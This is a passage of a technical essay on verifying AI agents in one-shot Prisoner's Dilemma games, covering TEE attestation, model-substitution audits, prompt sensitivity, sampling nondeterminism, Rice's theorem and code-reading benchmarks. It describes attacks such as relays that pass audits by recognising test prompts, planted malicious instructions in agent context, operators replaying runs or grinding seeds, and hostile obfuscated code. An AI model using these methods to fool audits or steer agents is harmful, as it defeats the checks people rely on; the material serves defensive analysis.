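Miao and colleagues report much better results when a relay replaces the model completely. Their test, published in October 2026, uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models have different favorites, so the test asks each question 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. A chi-squared test on each prompt gives a p-value, pⱼ, which is small when the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The J prompts are then combined as

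T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)] and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent becomes very large as pⱼ approaches zero, so one prompt that clearly separates two models can decide the result. The benchmark covered 16 models and all 240 ways of passing one off as another. For the four models tested at different sample sizes, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

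A player could ask for an agent whose attested loop runs this test on its model service and attaches the result to the quote. That would catch a service that always uses a cheaper model, but it would give less protection against deliberate cheating in a game:

- The test compares behavior, so it can't distinguish a new model from a new system prompt. A player may not mind false alarms of this kind, since a new prompt can also change the move. The bigger problem is missed changes. Two of the four models passed every audit under some of the alterations that the researchers classed as large.
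- A relay that recognizes the five prompts can send them to the genuine model and everything else to another.
- The test needs many answers, while a one-shot game may depend on one. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, Miao and colleagues could estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points. One false answer among 250 is 0.4%.

Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that an endpoint that passes today may not be consistent tomorrow.

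Cai and colleagues conclude that the most robust solution is to run the model itself in a TEE, with a graphics processor that supports confidential computing. Open-source code inside the TEE hashes the weights before using them. This setup reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%, with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15% with a single request. Anyone can compute the expected hash of a model with public weights. For a secret model, the hash proves only that the same name always refers to the same weights.

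### What changes after loading

Moving more components into the TEE doesn't help if they can change after the platform has measured them. TDX has a partial remedy in the four registers that software can add to while it runs. Adding a hash m to a register with value R gives

R′ = SHA-384(R ‖ m),

where ‖ joins the two values and SHA-384 is the hash function. Software can add entries but not remove or reorder them. A verifier takes the agent's list of entries, repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the register in the quote.

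In an audit of the framework that ran TEE_HEE, zkSecurity explains that the system records the hash of the application's configuration in a register before it creates or receives the keys for stored data and TLS connections. Applications can log later events in the same register, but this is optional. An agent that downloads a new system prompt every morning and logs nothing produces the same measurement before and after each download. A player who relies on the register therefore has to check the source code to confirm that the program logs each new file before using it.

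Memory is harder, because an agent's memory is supposed to change. An agent that remembers past games may treat the same counterpart differently next week, with no change to its code. Encryption stops an operator who controls the disk from reading or editing the agent's memories, but not from replacing them with an older copy, which is called a rollback attack. An operator could use one to make the agent forget that a counterpart had betrayed it, or to repeat a game whose result the operator disliked. One defense is to number every entry with a protected counter that can only go up, so that the agent can detect when the latest entries are missing.

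### Designs that measure more of the agent

Omega, a system described by Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, uses such counters and also measures most of the components in the table above. It runs several agents inside one protected virtual machine with a confidential graphics processor. Its attestation has three stages:

1. The hardware measures a small monitor program, which then measures the rest of the platform as it loads. The platform checks the graphics processor, and the user receives evidence for all of these.
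2. When someone first uses an agent, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, a set of rules about which tools and other agents it may contact.
3. After each task, Omega measures the input, the user's own policy and the result, and combines these with the earlier measurements in a signed report.

Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, and Omega can reuse most of this work. Swapping the model or an adapter would change the report. But the full report, like any evidence about an output, arrives too late for a simultaneous game.

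The hash does not cover the outside services an agent calls. Omega's rules can limit which tools an agent calls and with what arguments, but they don't guarantee that what a tool returns is true. The rules worked well against forbidden actions in tests that planted malicious instructions in the agent's context. Between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded with them. For one type, this depended on a user refusing to confirm the action.

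Blocking forbidden actions did not fully restore correct behavior. The best of the three models tested made the right tool call 99% of the time in normal conditions, 71.2% with the malicious instructions present, and 81% once the rules were also active. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C and D are both permitted moves, so a rule that only excludes forbidden actions would not stop a manipulated agent from choosing the wrong move.

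Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component behaves as expected once Omega has measured it. The assumption is reasonable for detecting tampering, but a player still has to find out what a given set of weights will do. The researchers evaluated an incomplete prototype that lacked the trusted boot process and the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the platform, although they did verify the attestation protocol with an automated prover.

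*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, finds that several of the hardware components are ready for limited use, but no established framework yet connects them end to end. It lists attestation across chains of agents as an open problem. If an attested agent hands its decision to a second agent, the player also needs evidence about the second agent and any agent it consults in turn.

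### A checklist for drawing the boundary

1. **Image.** Rebuild it from source, or find out who vouches for the link between the source and the hash. Establish what each register in this particular quote covers, and treat a register of zeros as covering nothing.
2. **Late inputs.** Search the source for everything the program loads after launch, including prompts, settings, adapters and downloads. Note whether the quote would reveal a change to each one, and whether you can read its contents.
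3. **Model.** Check whether it runs inside the TEE and whether measured code verifies its weights. If it runs elsewhere, list the service and every intermediary, and find out whether the operator controls any of them.
4. **Tools and other agents.** List those that can affect the move, and ask for separate evidence about each.
5. **Memory.** Find out who can write to it and whether the agent would notice an old copy.
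6. **Credentials.** Confirm that the key or account that delivers the move is the one in the quote. Look for anyone who can reset it, and for a date on which the program releases it.
7. **Updates and shutdown.** Check for remote logins and automatic updates. Agree on what happens if no move arrives.
8. **Control.** Write down who can change each item that the quote does not cover. If the operator can use any of them to turn C into D without your noticing, do not cooperate in a one-shot game, however good the agent's record is.

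## Tracing the inputs that can change the move

Suppose an agent passes every item on that checklist, so the measurement covers its loop, weights, system prompt and settings, the model runs inside the TEE, and nothing updates after launch. Its move can still vary, because it has to take in data to play. A language model learns about its surroundings only through its context window, the text it processes at one time (Bottazzi and Park, 2026, *Security awareness in LLM agents*), so whoever controls that text controls everything the model can take into account.

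The text given to an agent in a game can include a description of the game and its payoffs, the counterpart's messages, answers from tools, stored memories, and the date. Random draws may then affect the model's answer.

Stored memory alone can reverse a model's behavior. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often models cooperated in social dilemmas as the history in their prompts grew longer. In one game, with explicit reasoning turned off, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history, 99% with a history length of 1, 59% at 10 and 25% at 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated essentially every time at every length. In this game, an operator who decides how much history to load could therefore switch a GPT-OSS-20B agent between usually cooperating and usually not cooperating without changing its weights, but could not do this to a Gemma-3-12B agent.

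### How an operator steers fixed code

The operator supplies the machine's power, its network connection and usually its storage, so most inputs pass through systems the operator controls. Jin and colleagues' scheme, which puts a hash of the input and the response into the quote, exposes only some kinds of interference. The table shows how the scheme applies to four tactics.

| Tactic | Example | What a quote over inputs and output exposes |
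|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The operator describes the payoffs falsely | The false text, if the counterpart gets a copy to check against the hash |
| Withholding | The operator blocks a message or a tool's answer | A missing message, to the person who sent it; a missing tool answer only if the code records failed requests |
| Ordering | The operator delivers an apology before the insult it refers to | The order of arrival, if the hash covers the inputs in sequence; not the order of sending |
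| Replaying | The operator delivers last week's message again, or restarts the agent until it makes the desired move | An old message, if it carries a number or nonce that someone checks; discarded runs leave no trace |

A hash of the inputs does not show whether they were true. But the agent can request a quote over its inputs alone before it runs the model, so the counterpart can check them before either side moves.

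If the counterpart's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, the operator can delay or cut it but cannot rewrite the messages. A delay may still change the agent's move if the code treats silence as a refusal. The host's clock can also change the move. An agent that releases its passwords after seven days, as TEE_HEE did, will release them early if it takes the date from a host whose clock is fast.

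Restarting the agent is the hardest tactic to detect, because the quote from the run that the operator keeps is genuine. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 on a given input, and its operator wants it to defect. If the operator can run the agent n times and choose which move to deliver, the agent will cooperate only if all n runs produce cooperation. The probability of that is 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.35 for ten runs. A player who took q to be 0.9, the probability for a single run, would overestimate the chance of cooperation in the game.

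The program can prevent this by creating a new key at each launch and keeping it only in protected memory. The counterpart encrypts its message to that key and sends it once. A restarted program has a different key and can't read the message, so the operator can't repeat the game from that point. The player needs to confirm in the source that the program won't play without the message and that each launch produces only one move.

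### One changed number in the prompt

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that programs can cooperate based on a number that measures how much they differ. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put such a number in language models' prompts and recorded how their moves changed. They described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to the model and instructed it to maximize its own points. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points, mutual defection gave each player 1, and if only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. They also told the model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and that the other agent could see this too. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten answers for each value.

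| Model | Behavior as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of cases, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o, an older model | Mixed both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

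When the prompt left out similarity altogether, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

In their stated reasoning, many of the models that switched treated the score, written as a fraction b, as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating then has an average payoff of 2b and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that its choice could not affect the other player's, in which case defecting is better at any score. Philosophers dispute whether to treat one's own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, as evidential decision theory does, or to consider only what the choice causes, as causal decision theory does.

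The payoffs in the game's description also affect the switching point. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 6, the calculated threshold fell from 50% to 20%. With payoffs of 10 and 11, it fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma adjusted accordingly, almost always cooperating once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. An operator who writes the payoff table can therefore change the move without mentioning the counterpart.

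Wording also affected some models' moves when the logic stayed the same. The researchers replaced "90% similar" with "10% different" and reworded the other similarity levels the same way. Gemma stopped cooperating unless the stated difference was 0%, Claude Haiku defected throughout, and Gemini's behavior barely changed.

### Scores that carry no information

In another test, the prompt named the source of the score, such as agreement on a set of moral dilemmas or a personality questionnaire. Two of the sources were sequences of coin tosses and die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone plays. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated more as these random scores rose, as they did with the other scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded the random scores, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in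 some cases when the prompt stated only that a score existed and was unavailable.

Adding text that named a source also changed how Claude Haiku responded to the score. Its cooperation rose steadily and stayed high from 60% upward, whereas without a named source it had collapsed at high scores.

Two agents with identical weights therefore have the same response curve, but they may not make the same move. An agent with weights *w* cooperates with probability r_w(x), where x is its input. The hash fixes r_w, but the operator or the counterpart may supply x. Two agents with the same weights can make opposite moves because one prompt contains "40%" and the other "90%". The probability can also depend on any other detail of the prompt, so a player who has measured the curve under one wording can't assume that it holds under another.

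An operator can use this without lying. Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and gave the models those scores when they played. When the score came from agreement on moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 1.73. When it came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed, the average was 1.02, close to the payoff from universal defection. Both scores were accurate, and an operator choosing between them would have had a fair idea of the result.

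Ten answers per setting are enough to show large shifts but too few to establish high reliability. Even if a model cooperates in all ten, its true rate of cooperation could be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also chose the nine models partly for their cost, which left out the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers expect that later models may examine the source of a score more critically, but a player can't rely on that without testing the specific model and prompt that the counterpart will run.

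### Shared identity and shared reasoning

A model that cooperates with a copy of itself may be responding to the copy's identity or to the expectation that the copy will make the same decision. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these two possibilities in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when they expected both to match their own decisions equally often, so their cooperation with copies came from an inference about correlated decisions rather than loyalty to their own kind.

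Studies of labels alone have had mixed results. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a repeated public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Kundu and colleagues note that contributions changed when the prompt called the other player the same model instead of another AI agent. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested coordination games and found that information about the other player's identity had only small average effects, none statistically significant. However, the effects differed greatly between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

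The finding of Za and colleagues means that a matching model hash is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Two different models may expect to decide alike and cooperate, while two copies of the same model may not if their prompts differ. An attestation quote that names the model could even mislead an agent that treats a shared name as proof of shared reasoning. How a program should use its counterpart's hash as an input is a separate problem.

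Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" changed the behavior of different model families in opposite directions. They built a method that predicts a model's behavior in new scenarios after five to ten calibration scenarios. Its average R² was 0.51, which means it explained about half of the variation, and its best was 0.70. The method is useful for choosing which agents to test further, but it leaves too much variation unexplained to set q near 1 for a single high-stakes game.

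### A claimed TEE and an attested one

An agent's prompt may include a line of text containing its counterpart's attestation quote, or the result from a tool that checked the quote, and that line can change the agent's move. Bottazzi and Park tested how ten models use such a line.

The researchers had already let language models negotiate confidentially in the board game Diplomacy. They expected stronger alliances but saw fewer and weaker ones, and suspected that the models did not treat the negotiations as confidential. In the new experiment, each model acted as the agent of an inventor trying to sell an idea to an investor. If an investor can learn the idea and then refuse to pay, the inventor has good reason to stay silent. The inventor's agent can safely explain everything inside a TEE that erases the conversation unless the two sides agree. The researchers took disclosure as a sign that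 the model believed in the protection, and had another model score each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

The experiment covered ten inventions, with five runs per model for each invention and type of evidence, or 2,000 runs in all.

| Evidence in the prompt | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| Statement that there is no TEE | 0.303 |
| Statement that there is a TEE | 0.445 |
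| The same statement and a passed attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.091 |

The unsupported statement raised average disclosure by 0.142, about six times the further increase from a passed attestation. That further increase was small because large increases in some models offset large decreases in others. When the attestation passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163 and GPT-4o's also fell by about 71%. Seven of the ten models disclosed more after a pass, and three disclosed less. After a failure, all ten disclosed less, by 40% to 99%.

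To compare the models, Bottazzi and Park divided the effect of the passed attestation by the combined size of its effect and the effect of the bare claim:

ARI = (d₃ − d₂) / (|d₂ − d₁| + |d₃ − d₂|),

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are a model's scores in the first three rows. A value of 1 means that only the attestation mattered, 0 means that only the claim did, and a negative value means that a valid attestation reduced disclosure. The models ranged from −0.81 to 0.97, with a median of about 0.5.

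Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The first claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the experiment had no condition with an unrelated tool failure, and any failed check might have made the models cautious. The experiment also used text stating the result instead of a real TEE or quote, and it measured disclosure, not cooperation. However, a model in a real deployment would also receive only text.

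Under the earlier threshold, a player who presents a valid quote needs the agent to cooperate in response, and this response varied most. A builder can avoid the problem by checking the quote in ordinary code and letting that code determine what follows. If the model has to interpret a line that reads "attestation: true", the player needs to know how that model responds to the line and whether the operator could have written it.

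### Why the same prompt can produce two moves

Controlling the entire prompt may not be enough to determine the move. Kundu and colleagues print two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the same prompt, with the score at 80%. In one, the model calculated that cooperating would bring 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and it cooperated. In the other, it reasoned that two rational players would both choose the dominant move, and it defected.

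The usual cause is sampling. A language model computes a score, the logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A sampler turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

and draws one token at random. The temperature T sets how much the draw favors the leading token. If the logit for C is 2 higher than the logit for D and nothing else is likely, the model picks C 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the sampler simply takes the highest logit. Kundu and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Whoever sets the temperature can change the chance of cooperation, so it belongs inside the measurement.

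The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, which repeats the same sequence when started from the same seed. But fixing the seed, or setting the temperature to 0, does not guarantee the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still diverged at a small number of positions across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order changes between identical requests. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the graphics processor's routines, called kernels, divide up their additions differently for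 different batch sizes. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control how busy the server is, so their results appear to vary at random.

### How large the rounding effect is

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

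Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With the 32-bit format FP32, both standard deviations were zero. Reasoning models write long chains of text in which the two most likely next tokens are often almost tied, and one early change can alter the rest of the chain.

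Near-ties also explain the results of *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026), which measured small models. Moving a request from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed the leading token in 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. Small rates add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.3% chance of changing, about 53% of 250-token answers would contain a change. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed between the two batch sizes. Training the model to widen the gap between its two highest logits reduced this to 38.1% but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

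These studies measured changes in text and test scores, not in moves. Rounding is unlikely to change the move of an agent that outputs a single token and gives C a much higher probability than D. The risk is greater for an agent that reasons at length or whose inputs put it close to the point where it switches moves.

Rounding can give the operator another way to steer the agent. A given batch size always produces the same result, so the variation is not truly random, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64. An operator who can send extra requests to the agent's server could try the few versions of the calculation and keep the one it prefers.

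### What a fixed seed and fixed kernels achieve

According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), seeding addresses the randomness of sampling, while deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving address the numerical differences. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels to generate 1,000 answers about Feynman, and all of them were identical.

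This slows generation. In the lab's own test, 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the slower kernels by processing each prompt alone, then generating the answers in batches that are always padded to the same size. It also ties the random numbers to the request, not to its place in the batch. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.

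Zhao and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the same prompt and seed produce the same tokens regardless of what else the server is doing. The guarantee holds only if the weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work among processors stay the same. A different chip or a new kernel version can still change the tokens. A player who wants to reproduce a move therefore needs all of these details, and the measurement should cover the software.

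Builders should also test for determinism at more than one input length, because batching can affect some lengths and not others. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's models, batching had no effect on 512-token inputs but disturbed more than half of the steps on 384-token inputs at batch sizes of 8 and 16.

Once the seed and the arithmetic are fixed, the agent's inputs, including the seed, fully determine its move. Fixing the seed makes matters worse if the operator chooses it, because the operator can try seeds until one produces the move they want. If the agent cooperates 90% of the time, the operator would need to try about ten seeds, on average, to find one that makes it defect.

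The two sides can instead choose the seed together. The program draws a secret number r₁ inside the TEE and puts its hash in a quote. The counterpart replies with its own number r₂, and the program uses hash(r₁ ‖ r₂) as the seed. The operator can't pick the seed, and restarting the program produces a new r₁ that doesn't match the published hash. The counterpart can't compute the move in advance either, because r₁ is still secret. After the game the program reveals r₁, and a counterpart with the same weights, inputs and hardware can rerun the model to check the move.

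## Predicting the move from source code

A player who has an agent's program and all of its inputs, including the random seed, can find the agent's move by running the program. Before a game, the player usually lacks some of the inputs and has to work out from the source what the program would do with them. Rice's theorem rules out a method that always does this correctly for every program, but a player doesn't need a method that general.

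### Rice's theorem and its proof

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It is about the function a program computes, meaning what the program outputs for each input, including inputs on which it runs forever and outputs nothing. A property of such functions is nontrivial if some programs compute a function with the property and others compute one without it. Rice proved that for every nontrivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property.

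The property "outputs C on input x" is nontrivial, because some programs always output C and others always output D, so Rice's theorem applies to it. The theorem doesn't apply to "has this hash", which is a property of the program's text that a player can check instantly.

To prove the case of cooperation, suppose someone had a checker that could read any program and always report correctly whether it cooperates on input x. Take any computation at all, written as a program M running on data w, and put it inside an agent:

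```python
def agent(x):
    run(M, w)
    return "C"
```

The agent cooperates if M finishes and never moves if M runs forever. The checker's report would therefore show whether M finishes, for every M and w.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. If one could, someone could write a program that takes the text of a program p, uses the algorithm to find out whether p finishes when given its own text, and then runs forever if p would finish and stops if p would not. Given its own text, this program would finish if and only if it did not finish, which is a contradiction. The algorithm therefore can't exist, and neither can the checker.

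The general theorem follows from the same construction. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property in question, we replace the agent's last line with a program that has it. The combined program then has the property exactly when M finishes. If the program that never outputs anything has the property, we use a replacement that lacks it, and the combined program then lacks the property exactly when M finishes.

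### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but a player can still be sure what some programs will do. For example, a program consisting only of `return "C"` always plays C. A checker that may also answer "unknown" can be right every time it answers "C" or "D". The theorem implies only that this checker will answer "unknown" for some programs, and the player can defect against those.

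*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports a 2013 contest between programs that read each other's source. A comment on it points out that a program can cooperate with every opponent that always cooperates and defect against every opponent that always defects by running the opponent on some test input and copying the answer. But no program can cooperate with all opponents that always cooperate and defect against every other opponent, because that would require an exact test for whether a program always cooperates.

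Another commenter there wrote that analyzing an opponent's source code guarantees nothing interesting about the opponent unless the code was written to be easy to analyze. A builder who wants cooperation has good reason to write such code. Against a player who defects when in doubt, an agent can earn 3 if its code is readable but at most 1 if it isn't.

Time limits remove the difficulty in the proof above. If the rules count an agent that has not moved after T steps as defecting, a player can learn what any program does with a known input by running it for T steps. Rice's theorem does not apply here because whether a program outputs C within T steps depends on its speed as well as the function it computes.

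### Cost, unknown inputs, and inputs that include the player

Running the counterpart's program can take too much time or computing power. In the 2013 contest, each program had ten seconds to move. An entrant called Quinn submitted one that waited nine seconds before defecting against most opponents, to hurt anyone who ran it more than once. Another entrant, HonoreDB, submitted a program that ran its opponents at least twice. Running Quinn's program that many times took at least 18 seconds, so HonoreDB's program ran out of time and scored 0 while Quinn's scored 1. Several other entrants had protected themselves with a timer. Any slow agent poses the same problem. If it reasons for an hour on expensive hardware, a player who wants to predict its move by running it needs an hour on similar hardware.

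Unknown inputs are a harder problem, and a time limit doesn't solve it. The following agent takes a number n, runs M for n steps and then stops:

```python
def agent(n):
    if finishes_within(M, w, n):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The agent moves on every input, and a player can find its move for any particular n. But it cooperates for every n only if M never finishes, so no algorithm can decide, for all agents of this kind, whether they always cooperate. Limiting the size of n makes the question decidable but still impractical to answer. If n is a 64-bit number, a player who tests a billion values per second needs about 585 years to test them all.

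An operator can write an agent whose source code doesn't reveal whether it will defect. For example, the agent could hash its operator's configuration file and defect if the hash matches a value stored in the code. A reader can see the line that makes the agent defect, but can't compute which file would trigger it or tell whether anyone has such a file. That line is still reason enough to refuse the program.

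The third obstacle arises when the counterpart's input includes the player's own program. Suppose that program contains a predictor that needs up to T steps. The counterpart can write an agent that runs this predictor on the agent itself and then plays the opposite of the prediction. The prediction is then always wrong, provided the agent has slightly more than T steps, so that it can finish running the predictor. A reliable predictor therefore needs more time than the programs it predicts, and two players can't each have more time than the other. A person or an outside certifier can avoid this problem by analyzing the counterpart's program before the game, taking as long as necessary, and giving the player's agent only the verdict. A related problem is that two programs that each run the other before moving never finish, although programs that search for proofs about each other sometimes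 can.

### Restricted languages and proofs shipped with the code

A player can accept only programs written in a restricted language. In a very simple one, the program receives a fixed number of yes-or-no facts and combines them with `if` and `else`. With three facts, such as whether the quote is valid, whether the hash is on an agreed list and whether the payoffs match an agreed table, there are eight possible inputs, and the player can try them all. With twenty facts there are about a million inputs, which are still easy to try.

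More expressive languages give weaker guarantees. Commenters on the 2013 contest discussed a language that allows only primitive recursion, where every loop has a limit fixed before it starts, so every program stops. But a builder can still use this language to write the agent that runs M for n steps, so the player has no general way to decide whether a program cooperates on every input. One participant objected that entrants could no longer run arbitrary opponents, but they could still run an opponent for a limited number of steps, which is all a contest with a time limit requires.

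The builder can instead send a proof along with the code. Cirillo and Riely, in *Access Control Based on Code Identity for Open Distributed Systems*, point out that the original author of a compiled program may be the only party able to establish much about it. Proof-carrying code therefore has the author produce the proof, which the recipient can check with little computation, but the two sides have to agree in advance on which property to prove.

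Cirillo and Riely argue that analyzing a program's code is especially important with attestation, because attestation identifies only the program's initial state. They treat "has this exact hash" as an extreme case of a property that code can have. In their formal model, a relying party keeps a list that assigns hashes to classes of programs with known properties. A player could do the same and cooperate with any attested program in the right class, instead of requiring one reference value.

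In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we might want to prove that, for every file the operator can load, the agent plays C if the counterpart passes an agreed check and D otherwise. This can't be proved for the ten-line agent from the beginning, because the operator's file alone decides its move. If the builder changes the code so that the check alone sets the move and the file controls only something harmless, such as the log format, the proof is short. It has to show that the file's contents never reach the variable `move`. Researchers call this kind of property non-interference, and Cirillo and Riely list it among those that people can often establish by examining code without running it.

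A player could use such a proof as follows:

1. Write the property, or agree on its exact wording with the counterpart.
2. Receive the program and the proof.
3. Check the proof with the player's own copy of the checker, and reject any assumption the two sides did not agree on.
4. Confirm that the program in the proof has the measurement in the quote.
5. Defect if any step fails.

### The 2013 tournament

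The contest reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* had 21 entries, written in the programming language Scheme. Each played one round against every other entry. The top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Glass cites this result as evidence of how thoroughly attempts to analyze source code failed.

The organizer ran each match only once, which weakens the evidence. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, so gaps of a few points could easily be luck. A commenter then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and published the averages.

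| Entrant | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Ignored the code and defected about 80% of the time |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Ignored the code and chose each move half the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Ignored the code and chose each move half the time |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Ran its opponents, and defected in every match of the original run |
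| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | In the original run, cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated |

The two programs that did best on average used their opponents' code, so the original ranking doesn't show that reading code was useless. But reading code didn't produce much cooperation, since both programs defected almost all the time. Selbram, who had written a program meant to copy opponents that passed an extra test, had expected far more mutual cooperation than occurred.

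Some failures came from ordinary bugs. One program crashed whenever it ran an opponent that used Scheme's `eval` command. Another program's author noticed before submitting it that it defected against itself and cooperated with a program that always defects. A commenter suggested that the most serious entrants had focused on outwitting one another and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field.

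Running a program once and copying its answer also fails against random opponents, because the real move is a new draw. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, copying one trial run of an opponent that cooperates 20% of the time earns 1.56 on average, while always defecting earns 1.8. To predict such an opponent, a player has to recognize from the code or from repeated runs that the opponent is random.

### Language models as readers of code

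Language models now read unfamiliar code well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built a benchmark, SPARC, from 239 published strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs averaged 76 lines, and 85 used random numbers. A model read each program and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

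The models were given three versions of the code. The masked version had its comments removed and its strategy names replaced. The obfuscated version also had its function and variable names replaced with meaningless strings.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
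| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering immediately | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models evidently followed the programs' logic, not just recognized names. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than these and would probably score higher.

All the models did worse on random strategies, and part of that error is unavoidable. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round has only a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten rounds, so even a reader who understands it perfectly will often give the wrong answer.

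An accuracy of 88% does not by itself give q, the chance that an agent cooperates with a player who passes its check, because q also depends on how common cooperative programs are. Suppose a model classifies both cooperative and uncooperative programs correctly 88% of the time. If half of the programs are cooperative, 88% of those it classifies as cooperative really are. If only a tenth of the programs are cooperative, that figure falls to 45%, and the smallest d at which cooperating is the better choice rises from 0.53 to 0.81. SPARC also tested only one opponent, which always cooperated, whereas a player in a one-shot game needs to know what the agent does against a defector too.

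When the input is known, a player would do better to run a deterministic program than to have a model read it. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs. Reading is more useful for questions about many inputs at once, such as whether anything in the operator's file can change the move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used an automated form of reading, called taint analysis, to measure how much programs relied on their opponents' code. Taint analysis marks one input and traces every variable and condition that the input affects. A player could mark the operator's file and see whether it affects the move.

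### Code written to mislead

The strategies in SPARC came from a public library whose contributors wanted others to understand their work. The obfuscation changed names but left the programs' structure intact, and the prompt told the models this. A hostile author can also change the structure, and can test programs on readers before choosing which one to submit. If a model misreads 12% of the variants of a hostile program, and the author can test them on the same model, the author will need about eight attempts on average to find one that it misreads. The model's average accuracy is then almost no guide to whether it has correctly read the program the player receives.

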